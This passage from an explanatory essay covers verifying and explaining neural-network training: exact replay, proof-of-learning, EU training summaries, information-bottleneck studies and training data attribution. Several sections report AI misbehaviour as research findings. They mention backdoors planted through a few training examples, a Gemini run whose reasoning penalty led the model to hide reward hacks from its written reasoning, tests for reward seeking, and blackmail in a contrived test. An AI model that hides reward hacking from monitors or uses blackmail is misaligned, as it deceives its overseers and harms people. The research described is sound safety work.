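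- Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, but NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors normally keep them.
- The same seed produces three different random sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU.

Gensyn's software uses the same convention everywhere. For random numbers, it calculates each value directly from the seed and the value's position, so the values don't depend on how the machine divides up the work.

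These discrepancies are tiny, and in some networks they stay tiny. The one-weight network described earlier halves any difference in its weight at every update. But suppose the loss is (w² − 1)²/4, which is lowest at w = 1 and w = −1. With a step size of 0.5, the update is

w′ = w + 0.5w(1 − w²)

While w is close to zero, each update multiplies it by about 1.5. A weight that starts at 0.000001 gets very close to 1 within 40 updates, and one that starts at −0.000001 gets equally close to −1. A rounding error could therefore determine whether the weight ends up near 1 or −1, although the loss is zero at both values.

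Large networks can behave more like this second example. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing a single bit in the initial parameters led to vastly different final models. The demon would therefore need to know the order of the arithmetic as well as the inputs and initial weights. If threads finished in an unpredictable order and nobody logged it, the demon could compute a valid training run that differs from the one that took place.

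### What exact replay costs

Fixing the order of the arithmetic slows the computation. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that matrix multiplication loses about 20% of its speed, so each multiplication takes about 25% longer. The figure comes from programs for running finished language models, so the slowdown in training may be different. It evidently doesn't prevent training a frontier model, since the same paper reports that the whole training system for DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic. NVIDIA published a guide to deterministic training with its own software in 2026, which *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) cites.

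According to *CertiSum* (2026), systems that fix the order of addition give the same result from run to run, but not across hardware from different vendors. The paper also finds that training with four-bit numbers is more sensitive to how developers divide the work among GPUs than training with 16-bit numbers. But such short numbers may make the problem easier to solve. A running total with enough digits never has to round, so the order of addition doesn't matter. *CertiSum* uses 200 steps of training an eight-billion-parameter model to estimate how many digits this would take.

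Checking the run is the more demanding part, because a full replay repeats all of the original computation. If a run used 1,000 GPUs for 30 days, one of those GPUs would need about 82 years to replay it. But many people can share the work by replaying the stretches between checkpoints, which can be done in any order. Gensyn relies on this, asking independent auditors to check individual steps on ordinary hardware until together they have covered the whole run.

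### Can people check the records?

Gensyn's model is a counterexample to Boge and Grünke's remark that nobody can simply check records of unguided training steps. An outsider can recompute any of the model's training updates and compare every bit of the result with the recorded one.

The remark is still true of most networks, though the lack of guidance has little to do with it. Donaghy and colleagues sort models by how much their developers disclose. Developers of closed models such as Claude and Gemini publish neither the weights nor the training data. Developers of open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek release the weights but only some information about the data. OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia come with weights, data and a training recipe, but someone who follows the recipe will get slightly different weights because of rounding.

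Most of these obstacles come from secrecy, cost or habit. Some information, such as the order in which threads finished, becomes impossible to recover, but only because nobody fixed or recorded it at the time. Nobody can exactly reproduce ratings from people or responses from live websites either, so when training uses them, the record has to contain them.

Many questions don't require exact replay, though. If ten reruns with different rounding all produce the same error, the rounding is probably not relevant to that error. Checkpoints alone can also be useful. Apollo Research and OpenAI had developed a test for whether reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and a program scores its answers, makes a model aim for whatever earns a high score instead of the intended task. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied this test to published checkpoints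 of Olmo 3 from before and after that stage, which an outsider could do without replaying any updates. The effect that Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported did not appear in Olmo 3.

### Evidence that a model came from a stated run

A training record can also be evidence of where a model came from. In proof-of-learning, a method published in 2021, a developer hands over saved checkpoints and the data used to train between them. A verifier reruns the training between some of the checkpoints and accepts the record if the results are close enough to the saved ones.

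Because of rounding, the verifier has to accept small differences between the recorded and recomputed results, and a dishonest developer might hide a small change within that margin. Spot checks can also miss a change. If a developer tampered with 10 of 10,000 stretches and the verifier recomputed 100 at random, the chance of catching at least one would be about 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 10%. Small changes matter because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, a few training examples can be enough to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

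With exact replay, auditors don't need to set a tolerance, and they leave no gaps if they check every step. Gensyn's whole run also ends in a single hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if any bit of the underlying data changes. Donaghy and colleagues conclude that the hash definitively proves that the model was trained as declared. That seems right if the auditors cover every step, but the hash doesn't show whether the declared training was safe. If someone had planted a backdoor in the published data, every step would still pass the audit, although investigators could search that data for it. The record of one run also doesn't show how many others the developer tried and discarded before choosing it.

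### What the European Union requires

The public documentation that the law requires is much less detailed. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires this summary to cover every stage of training and to have three parts: general information about the provider, model and data; a list of data sources; and certain aspects of how the provider processed the data.

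For material taken from the web, providers must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content they took from each. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or the top 1,000 domains. Providers don't have to name individual works or give the exact mix of sources, and they report the amount of each type of data only as one of three very broad ranges. They must name private datasets from third parties only if the datasets are already publicly known, though separate rules apply to those that rightsholders license commercially.

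Nobody could replay a training run from the summary, because it doesn't include the data order, the seeds or the initial weights. Two runs that produced very different models could have identical summaries. The European Commission designed the summary mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and deliberately limited the detail to protect trade secrets. The EU's AI Office can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it won't check whether a provider used a particular work. A copyright holder may learn from the summary that a provider collected a lot of material from a certain website, but not whether a given article influenced the model.

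### A penalty on written reasoning

A case from Google shows how knowing a model's history can help explain its behaviour. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, such as when a program passes its tests without solving the problem.

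Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an analysis of an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

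Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was hacking less. If the number of hacks grew in line with the associated features, from, say, 100 to 126, the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen only slightly, from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46.

These trends came from the record of the run, and knowing how the penalty worked suggested an explanation. But the trends alone don't establish the cause. The model might have mentioned hacking less for another reason, such as its reasoning getting shorter. The best evidence came from a second, comparable run, where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. One comparison between small runs can't rule out every other difference between them, but it makes the penalty by far the most likely cause. The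 analysis didn't require replaying the updates.

Comparing training runs can also identify a cause without revealing which training examples were responsible. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Gemini that had learned from example responses written by another model, its "teacher". It showed unwanted behaviours, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test. By varying the training, they traced both largely to the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the behaviours, but deleting the same prompts from the training data did not, apparently because the remaining data were enough to pass the behaviours on. Although they had the training data, Engels and Nanda could not say which examples, or which characteristics of the examples, were responsible.

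## Tracing information through the layers during training

A complete training record is too detailed for anyone to read, so researchers have looked for ways to summarize a run. To reduce method-induced opacity, Boge and Grünke rely on tracking how much information each layer carries. This approach comes from *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), in which Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby summarized each layer at each moment of training with two numbers. They thought they could see two distinct phases of learning in these numbers.

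### Mutual information

Both numbers are amounts of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about a quantity X is its entropy,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over the possible values x and p(x) is the probability of each. The result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and two separate fair coins have 2 bits. The mutual information between X and another quantity T is

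I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

where H(X|T) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows T.

Suppose a network's input is two independent random bits, A and B, and one of its units copies A. Someone who sees only the unit knows A but not B, so their uncertainty about the input falls from 2 bits to 1. The unit therefore carries 1 bit of information about the input. If the correct label equals A, the unit also carries 1 bit of information about the label. If the label is the exclusive-or of A and B, the unit carries no information about it, because the label is 1 half the time whatever A is. A second unit that copies B also carries no information about the exclusive-or, but the two units together determine it.

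Mutual information depends only on which inputs a layer distinguishes, not on how much its outputs for them differ. A unit that outputs 0.3 when A is 0 and 0.30001 when A is 1 carries the full bit, although the next layer might hardly react to the difference. Mutual information with the input also doesn't show what the information is about, since a unit that copies A and a unit that copies B each carry 1 bit.

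### The information plane and the bottleneck

Let X be the input, Y the correct label and T the activity of a layer. The information plane is a graph that shows each layer as a point, with the mutual information I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. Suppose the input is two independent, fair bits, A and B, and the label is A. A layer that copies only A is at (1, 1), a layer that copies both bits is at (2, 1), and a layer that always gives the same output is at (0, 0). Each layer's point moves as training changes the weights.

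Tishby and others had proposed in 1999 that a good representation of X keeps what is relevant to Y and discards the rest. Their "information bottleneck" objective is to minimize

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where β is a positive number that sets how much a bit about the label is worth. With β = 2, the layer that copies only A scores 1 − 2 = −1, while copying both bits and copying neither both score 0. Keeping A and dropping B is therefore best. With β = 0.5, copying A scores 0.5, so it is better to drop everything. Varying β traces a curve of the best possible trade-offs, and no layer can lie above it.

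Stochastic gradient descent minimizes the loss, not this objective. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that it still brings the layers close to the curve, because a network first learns to fit the labels and then discards information about the input that the labels don't require. If that were true in general, researchers could describe in a sentence or two what millions of unguided updates achieve.

### The 2017 experiment

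Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose a task small enough that they could count every case. The input was 12 binary digits, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns and an entropy of 12 bits, and the network had to sort the patterns into two classes. They trained 50 networks with up to seven hidden layers, starting from different random weights, and averaged the results. To calculate the mutual information, they divided the range of each unit's activation, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and recorded which patterns produced each combination of bins.

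One passage in the paper gives the hidden units' function as the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, and another gives it as the arctangent. Tanh is almost certainly right, because its outputs lie between −1 and 1, as the bins do, while the arctangent's range from about −1.57 to 1.57. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and also describe the units as tanh. The choice of function turned out to matter a great deal. Tanh is an S-shaped function that turns any large positive number into almost 1 and any large negative number into almost −1. A unit that operates near these limits is called saturated.

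During the first few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the label. Over the following thousands of epochs, their measured information about the input fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby interpreted this as a short fitting phase followed by a long compression phase. When they trained on 5% of the patterns instead of 85%, the second phase also removed information about the label. They attributed this loss to overfitting.

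Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of the batches. Early in training, in what they called the drift phase, the average gradient was much larger than its variation between batches, so successive updates mostly pushed the weights in the same direction. In the later diffusion phase, the variation was much larger than the average, so the weights wandered at random while the training error stayed small. They argued that this wandering erases details of the input that don't affect the label.

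They also claimed that compression explains why extra layers help. They compared networks with one to six hidden layers. The network with six had full information about the label within 400 epochs, but the network with one still didn't after 10,000. In their account, each layer receives input that the previous layer has already compressed, so it has less to discard.

In *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Shwartz-Ziv (2022) considers it meaningless to interpret single weights or even single neurons, because many networks with quite different weights do the task almost equally well. This conclusion doesn't follow, since two programmers can write very different code for the same task and each can still explain what every line of their own version does.

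### How binning can produce compression

Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression phase disappeared from the hidden layers, and their measured information about the input only increased. Using a different method to estimate the information, the researchers found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images.

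They used a model of a single hidden unit to trace the difference to saturation. For example, suppose the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 are equally likely, the unit outputs tanh(w × input), and the output range is divided into 30 bins, each about 0.067 wide.

| Weight w | Outputs for inputs 1 and 2 | Bins that the four inputs occupy | Binned information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 and 0.020 | 2 | 1 bit |
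| 1 | 0.762 and 0.964 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 5 | 0.99991 and almost exactly 1 | 2 | 1 bit |

The unit gives four different outputs at all three weights, so its exact output always carries 2 bits about its input. The binned information rises and then falls only because the number of outputs that share a bin changes. Networks usually start with small weights that grow during training, so tanh units tend to pass through all three rows of the table. ReLU has no upper limit, so a larger weight only spreads its positive outputs further apart.

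Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point about the whole 2017 experiment. With tanh units and almost any choice of weights, no two of the 4,096 patterns produce exactly the same activations in a layer. Someone who knew the exact activations could therefore identify the pattern, so H(X|T) is 0 and

I(X;T) = 12 − 0 = 12 bits

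in every layer and every epoch. Even a layer of three units carries all 12 bits, since its activations can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. The true mutual information cannot fall, so the measured fall must come from the binning. If the bins sort the patterns into 1,024 groups of four, for example, someone who knows only the group is still uncertain by 2 bits, and the estimate is 10 bits. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the measurement with smaller and smaller bins, the curves flattened out towards 12 bits.

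If the inputs vary continuously, the true value is usually infinite, and any finite estimate again depends on the bins. Rounding on a real computer acts as a kind of binning. In the common 32-bit format, for example, tanh gives exactly 1 for any input above about 9. But the rounding steps are far finer than 30 bins, and the next layer receives the unbinned activations.

### What the measured curves track

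Goldfeld and colleagues then built networks in which a layer can lose information. They added a little random noise to the output of every hidden unit, both during and after training. If two inputs produce activations that differ by less than the typical size of the noise, the noisy activations passed to the next layer often can't be traced to one input or the other. Small amounts of noise barely affected the results. On MNIST, networks without noise and networks with noise of standard deviation 0.05 both made about 50 errors on average.

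In a noisy version of the 2017 network, information about the input did fall. In the fifth layer, for instance, it rose until epoch 28 and began to drop around epoch 80. As it dropped, plots of the three units' activations showed inputs from the same class moving into tight clusters, until the noise made them hard to tell apart. The binned estimates rose and fell with the same clustering, and Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that earlier studies of networks without noise had been measuring clustering.

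This makes the 2017 curves more useful than the 12-bit argument alone suggests. They recorded a real change in the geometry of how the networks arranged their inputs, though not a loss of information. Geometry may matter more for a classifier, because a later layer can easily separate two distant clusters but may need very precise weights to separate two points that almost coincide. Mutual information does not distinguish these cases. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, also stresses that binned estimates depend on geometry, and calls estimating the true value for networks without noise "problematic, if not futile".

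### Compression and performance on new data

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's account was attractive largely because compression seemed to explain why networks do well on examples they haven't seen. Saxe and colleagues looked for networks that compressed without doing well on new examples, or did well without compressing. Besides tanh and ReLU networks, they used linear networks, whose units pass on their weighted sums unchanged, because they could calculate the mutual information in these exactly by assuming a fixed amount of noise. They found networks that did both, networks that did neither, and networks that did each without the other.

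| | Did well on new data | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Measured input information fell | The tanh network from the replication | A tanh network trained on 30% of the data |
| Measured input information did not fall | The ReLU network and a linear network | A linear network with as many training examples as inputs |

Goldfeld and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their noisy networks. The tanh network that compressed reached 97% accuracy, but its loss on test data began to rise around epoch 3,200 while two of its layers were still compressing. Another copy, trained with a penalty that discourages saturation, hardly compressed, yet it reached 98% accuracy and its test loss did not rise. Although these are only a few small networks, they show that compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new data.

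Saxe and colleagues also found evidence against the proposed mechanism, in which the randomness of the batches leads to compression. When they removed that randomness by training networks on the full dataset at every update, the tanh networks compressed about as much as before. The shift from drift to diffusion also appeared in networks that did not compress. Saxe and colleagues further argue that random wandering makes it uncertain which weights a run will end with, but that this is different from making one particular set of weights lose information about its inputs.

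Saxe and colleagues tested whether a network has to discard information when most of its input is noise, using a linear network with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. It fell while the network was still fitting the relevant inputs, not in a separate later phase, and the total information about the input showed no compression. Measuring only the total information in each layer can therefore miss the loss of information about irrelevant inputs.

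### The replies

In his thesis, Shwartz-Ziv answers that the ReLU results depend on a poor choice of bins. Saxe and colleagues had found the largest activation in any layer at any time during training and divided the range up to that value into 100 equal bins. If the largest activation was 100, a layer whose activations were all between 0 and 1 would fall entirely into the first bin, and the estimate would miss any changes within that range. Shwartz-Ziv similarly criticizes the fixed noise level in their other estimates.

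Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, adapted their estimates of information to the network's activity and found compression in networks whose units don't saturate, which refutes the idea that compression requires saturation. But the amount of compression varied a lot with the initial weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better performance on new data. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, increased compression while preventing overfitting. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard image networks even with tanh units, which saturate, so saturating units don't guarantee compression either.

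Shwartz-Ziv also lists studies that found compression in ReLU networks with other estimators, including one on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In that study, a separate network generated images from a layer's activity. As training went on, the generated images varied more in details unrelated to the class, which suggests that the layer no longer encoded those details. This is better evidence than a falling information estimate because it gives some idea of what the layer lost.

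He responds to the problem that the true value never changes by saying that researchers can add noise or bins only for measurement, and that Goldfeld's noisy networks behave much like ordinary ones. This is a reasonable way to study representations, but the amount of compression then depends partly on the noise the researcher chooses. The same problem affects his argument that compressing the input by M bits helps as much as multiplying the number of training examples by 2ᴹ, so that three bits would help as much as having eight times the data. In an ordinary tanh network, a different bin size could change the measured compression from three bits to one or five without changing the network or its performance.

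Later reviews do not clearly favor either side. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that any link between compression and generalization is not a simple causal one. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), which Shwartz-Ziv wrote with Yann LeCun, acknowledges that studies of compression in supervised learning have had inconsistent results.

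### Networks with a finite number of states

One way to resolve the dispute is to study networks whose activations can take only a few values, which serve as the network's own bins. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, trained networks with limited-precision activations and calculated the information exactly. They found a fitting phase in all hidden layers. Compression occurred in the output layer and in the last hidden layer of tanh networks, but not in hidden ReLU layers. Networks with many units per layer showed no compression because they lost no information even at low precision.

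Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, went further and used hidden units that output only 0 or 1. A layer of 10 such units has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states, and its information about the input equals the entropy of those states. But researchers have to estimate this entropy from a limited number of examples, which can make the estimate too low. A layer of 20 units has about a million possible states, and if all of them are equally likely, the true entropy is 20 bits. A researcher with 1,000 images will probably see 1,000 different states and estimate the entropy as log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The estimate cannot go higher however much information the layer carries, so a large decrease in the true entropy might not show up.

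Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that 10,000 test images are enough for layers of up to about 10 binary units. By this standard, many earlier studies are unreliable. A layer of eight units with 8-bit activations, as in some of the networks that Lorenzen and colleagues studied, has about 10¹⁹ states and would need about 10³⁵ examples. The criticism applies to conclusions about images in general, not about the particular images in a dataset. It doesn't apply to the original 2017 calculation, which covered all 4,096 possible inputs. Goldfeld and colleagues had the same problem earlier with MNIST. Even with two bins per unit, nearly all of the 10,000 images had their own combination of bins, so the information estimate stayed flat throughout training, although most individual units in one layer were compressing.

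Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 binary networks on four tasks, including the 2017 one, keeping mainly to layers that were small enough. They measured compression as the percentage fall from the highest value during training to the average over the last 50 epochs, so a layer that peaked at 8 bits and averaged 6 over those epochs compressed by 25%. Compression was at least 25% in a large majority of the experiments. In one MNIST network, a layer of 10 units ended with only slightly more than log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which suggests that it had settled into roughly one pattern for each digit.

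Compression was common, but it had no consistent relation to accuracy. The rank correlation between final input information and accuracy was −0.76 for one type of network on MNIST, where the more compressed networks did better, and 0.86 for another type on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, where they did worse. One reason is that a layer can also compress by losing information needed for the task. Another is that the networks in each comparison differed in weight decay, which can affect accuracy and compression separately. In the MNIST case, stronger weight decay increased the information about the input and reduced accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that compression itself helped.

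The order of events varied too. In the examples that Nothnagel and Geiger plotted, information about the input was highest in the first epoch, so it did not rise first. In a network trained on small colour photographs, most of the compression came early, before information about the label had increased much. Their measure counts any fall from the peak as compression, so it includes all of these cases. Their results are therefore good evidence that binary networks often discard information during training, but not that they do so in a distinct second phase.

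### Language models

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) looked for the two phases in large language models, using the published checkpoints of OLMo2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. These networks are far too wide for the methods above, so the paper used a softer kind of binning.

Researchers ran 10,000 samples of web text through a model and scaled each token's activation vector to the same length, so that only its direction mattered. They then compared each direction with a set of random reference directions and divided the token among them, giving the closest ones the largest shares. Averaging these shares over all tokens gives a distribution whose entropy measures how widely the directions spread. Repeating the calculation for a single word, such as "bank", measures how much spread remains when the word is known. The difference between the two entropies, averaged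 over all words, estimates how much information the activations carry about the input. To estimate information about the output, they repeated the calculation using the next token instead of the current one.

In the models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, information about the current token and information about the next token both rose at first. In a second phase, which began at about the time the loss started to level off, information about the current token slowly fell while information about the next token stayed high. When Conklin and colleagues counted the last three or four tokens as the input and the next three or four as the output, both kinds of information fell in the second phase. The model with 1 billion parameters completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted away from the theoretical optimum.

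The curves strikingly resemble those from 2017, but the quantities are different. Conklin and colleagues describe the 2017 networks as trained on MNIST, but those networks learned the 12-digit patterns, and their input was the whole pattern. In the language models, the input is one token or a few, out of a context of up to 512. This avoids the problem that the true value never changes, since the same word has different activations in different contexts. But a fall in information about the current word could mean that the model is using more of its activity to represent the context, not that it carries less information overall. Conklin and colleagues also found that larger models devote more of their representations to context, which fits this interpretation.

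Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from several developers. The ratio of output to input information had a correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks, while output information alone had almost none. The ratio did not predict how well models follow instructions. The models also differ in their data and training methods, which could explain both the ratio and the scores. The researchers suggest using the ratio to decide when to stop training, which would be a more direct test, but they leave this to future work. They also caution that their estimates are useful for comparing models on the same text but do not give the true entropy, so their claim that the models compress "optimally" is stronger than the measurements support.

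### How much of the two-phase picture is left

The fitting phase is well established but not very informative. A network's loss falls when its outputs predict the label better, so information about the label has to rise in any training run that works.

Compression often occurs during training, but not always. It occurs in some noisy networks, in most of the binary networks and, with a different definition of the input, in some language models. It doesn't always follow fitting, it doesn't require random batches, and it can accompany good or bad performance. Deeper networks did need fewer epochs in the 2017 task, but the explanation for this is much weaker now that the proposed mechanism has failed when tested.

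Even an accurate estimate would not show which features a layer has learned, which matters for Boge and Grünke's purpose. In the example of the tumours and rulers, suppose half of the photographs show a tumour, and only those include a ruler. A layer that records only the rulers and a layer that records only the tumours then each carry 1 bit about the input and 1 bit about the label. The two layers sit at the same point of the information plane and could have followed the same path to it. Researchers who inspect a network's circuits, the groups of connected units that carry out a particular step, have found phases of training that they can describe by what the network learns to do. The information plane shows only how much information a layer retains, not which photographs led the network to rely on rulers.

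## Tracing the influence of training examples

To test whether a particular photograph led a network to rely on rulers, researchers could remove it, train the network again and compare the two networks. Checking 50,000 photographs this way would take 50,000 training runs. Training data attribution methods estimate, without retraining, how a model's output would change if researchers removed certain training examples or changed their weight in the loss.

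### Following a difference through training

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, made the question of a training example's influence precise by imagining a second run. It starts from the same weights as the original run and uses the same batches in the same order, but skips one example whenever it comes up. Let d be the second run's weights minus the original run's weights at the same step.

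Until the example first appears in a batch, the two runs are identical and d is zero. When it appears, the original run subtracts ε/m times the example's gradient g, where ε is the step size and m is the batch size. The second run skips this subtraction, so its weights equal the original run's weights plus (ε/m)g.

From then on the runs have different weights, so even the examples they share produce slightly different gradients. If d is small, these gradients differ by about H times d. Here H is the curvature of the batch's loss, which is the rate at which its gradient changes as the weights change. Each update subtracts ε times the gradient, so it also takes about εHd off the difference. Both effects together give

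d′ = (1 − εH) d + (ε/m) g

where the last term applies only when the batch contains the removed example. In a network with many parameters, d and g are lists, H is a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian, and the 1 stands for the identity matrix.

The last term is the example's contribution to the update, which the second run lacks. It is small if the batch is large, or if the model already fits the example so well that its gradient is close to zero. The factor 1 − εH determines how later updates change an existing difference between the runs. They shrink the difference if the curvature is moderately positive, leave it unchanged if the curvature is zero, and enlarge it if the curvature is negative.

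In the one-weight network described earlier, ε is 0.5, m is 1 and H is 1, so each later update halves the difference. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and the targets are 1 and 0. The gradient for target 1 at a weight of 0 is 0 − 1 = −1, so skipping that target changes the weight by 0.5 × −1 = −0.5. The change stays at −0.5 if target 1 came last, but if it came first, the update for target 0 halves the change to −0.25. Both answers are correct, since without target 1 the weight would end at 0 instead of 0.5 or 0.25. The example therefore has twice as much influence when it comes last.

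The formula is exact here because the curvature never changes. In general it is a first-order estimate and can be badly wrong. In the earlier case with two equally good weights, 1 and −1, suppose that leaving out a training example moves the weight from 0.000001 to −0.000001 early in training. Training without that example then ends near −1 instead of 1, a change of about −2. But the formula uses the curvature along the original path, so the estimated change first grows and then shrinks to almost zero as the weight settles at 1.

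### Working backwards from an output

People usually care more about an output, such as the loss on one test image, than about the weights. The change in that loss is approximately the dot product of d and the gradient of the test loss, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Following d forwards takes a separate calculation for every training example. Hara and colleagues avoid this by starting with the gradient of the test loss and working backwards through the run, multiplying by 1 − εH at each step. When they reach a batch, they score each example in it with a dot product, so one backward pass scores the whole training set for one test question. They use the batches, step sizes and weights from every step, so they save these during training. Software can compute the product of H and a list directly, so they don't need to write out H, which would have a trillion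 entries for a network with a million parameters.

To test the scores, Hara and colleagues used training sets of only 200 examples, so that they could retrain the model without each example in turn. They compared the estimated and true influences using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. For logistic regression, a simple model with a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, tau was between 0.93 and 0.95 on three datasets. For neural networks with two layers of eight units, it was 0.75 on one dataset and 0.45 on the other two. A tau of 0.45 means that the scores put a random pair of examples in the right order just over 70% of the time.

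With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, this backward pass already follows the original run exactly, so the lower scores for neural networks probably reflect how poorly a straight-line estimate describes the removal of a whole example. Hara and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the estimate's error for non-convex losses, but it grows exponentially with the square root of the number of updates, so it guarantees very little for a long run.

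### Influence functions at the final weights

If training has settled near a minimum of the loss, researchers may not need the path at all. Suppose H and g hardly change any more. With n training examples, a given example appears in a fraction m/n of the batches, so skipping it adds εg/n to the difference per update on average. The difference stops changing when this equals the amount εHd that each update removes, which gives

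d = g / (nH)

or H⁻¹g/n for many parameters. The step size, the batch size and the order of the data have all dropped out.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, derived this formula differently, by asking how the weights that minimise the loss change when one training example counts slightly more or less. Statisticians had long used this technique for simpler models. Suppose a model with one weight minimises its average loss on 100 targets, half of them 1 and half 0. Its weight is 0.5, and the formula predicts that removing a target of 1 changes it by −0.5/100 = −0.005. The true change is about −0.00505.

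The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that training has reached its minimum, but neither is normally true of a neural network. Some directions may have negative curvature, so researchers often add a positive constant to the diagonal of H before inverting it. In flat directions, the formula can predict a much larger parameter change than training would produce. If the curvature is 0.001, the formula multiplies the gradient by 1,000, but 100 updates with a step size of 0.1 and a constant gradient would produce only about 1% of the predicted change.

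Koh and Liang tested the formula on logistic regression with the ten MNIST digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on a misclassified digit, the predicted changes closely matched those from retraining. They also tested a convolutional network, a type used for images, on the 100 most influential images. After removing each image, they continued training from the finished weights for 30,000 steps instead of starting again. This measures how the finished network adjusts when an image is removed, but not how the whole training run would have gone without it.

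In Hara's experiments, where retraining started from the beginning, influence functions had a tau of 0.70 to 0.85 for logistic regression and 0.27 to 0.54 for neural networks, lower than the backward pass's tau in every case.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proved that the two approaches converge under much weaker conditions than convexity. If the step size shrinks suitably and training settles into a local minimum fast enough, the difference d approaches the influence-function value, plus a part that lies in directions where the loss is completely flat and depends on the history of the run. In a small regression task on concrete strength, the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 90% late in training. Many large models stop training well before they settle, so their training path may still matter.

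One compromise is to track the training path only coarsely. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) divides the run into a few segments and uses average gradients and curvature within each. The estimate of an example's influence can reflect the step-size schedule and roughly when the example appeared, and it doesn't exaggerate influence in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

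### Credit at checkpoints

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a much simpler method called TracIn. In its ideal form, researchers measure the loss on a test example before and after every update, and attribute the change to the training example used for that update. These changes add up to the total change in the test loss over training.

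The credit assigned to a training example differs from the effect of removing it. The earlier one-weight network and loss, with a test example whose target is 1, illustrate the difference.

| Order of targets | Credit to target 1 | Rise in final test loss without target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 0 | 0.375 | about 0.219 |
| 0, then 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

In both orders, the update for target 1 moves the weight from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the test loss from 0.5 to 0.125. When target 0 comes afterwards, its update partly undoes this, but the credit for target 1 stays the same. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) gives a similar explanation of how TracIn differs from the other methods. TracIn takes the training set as given and divides the change in test loss during training among the examples, whereas the other methods concern the effect of changing the training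 set.

Garima and colleagues defend their version of the question with the example of duplicates. If a training set contains two copies of an image, removing one may not change the model, even though the two together affect it a great deal.

The practical form of TracIn needs only a few checkpoints. At each one, researchers take the dot product of the training and test examples' gradients and multiply it by the step size, then add up the results across checkpoints. The sum doesn't depend on when the run used the training example. Garima and colleagues see this as an improvement in one respect, since another run would use the examples in a different order.

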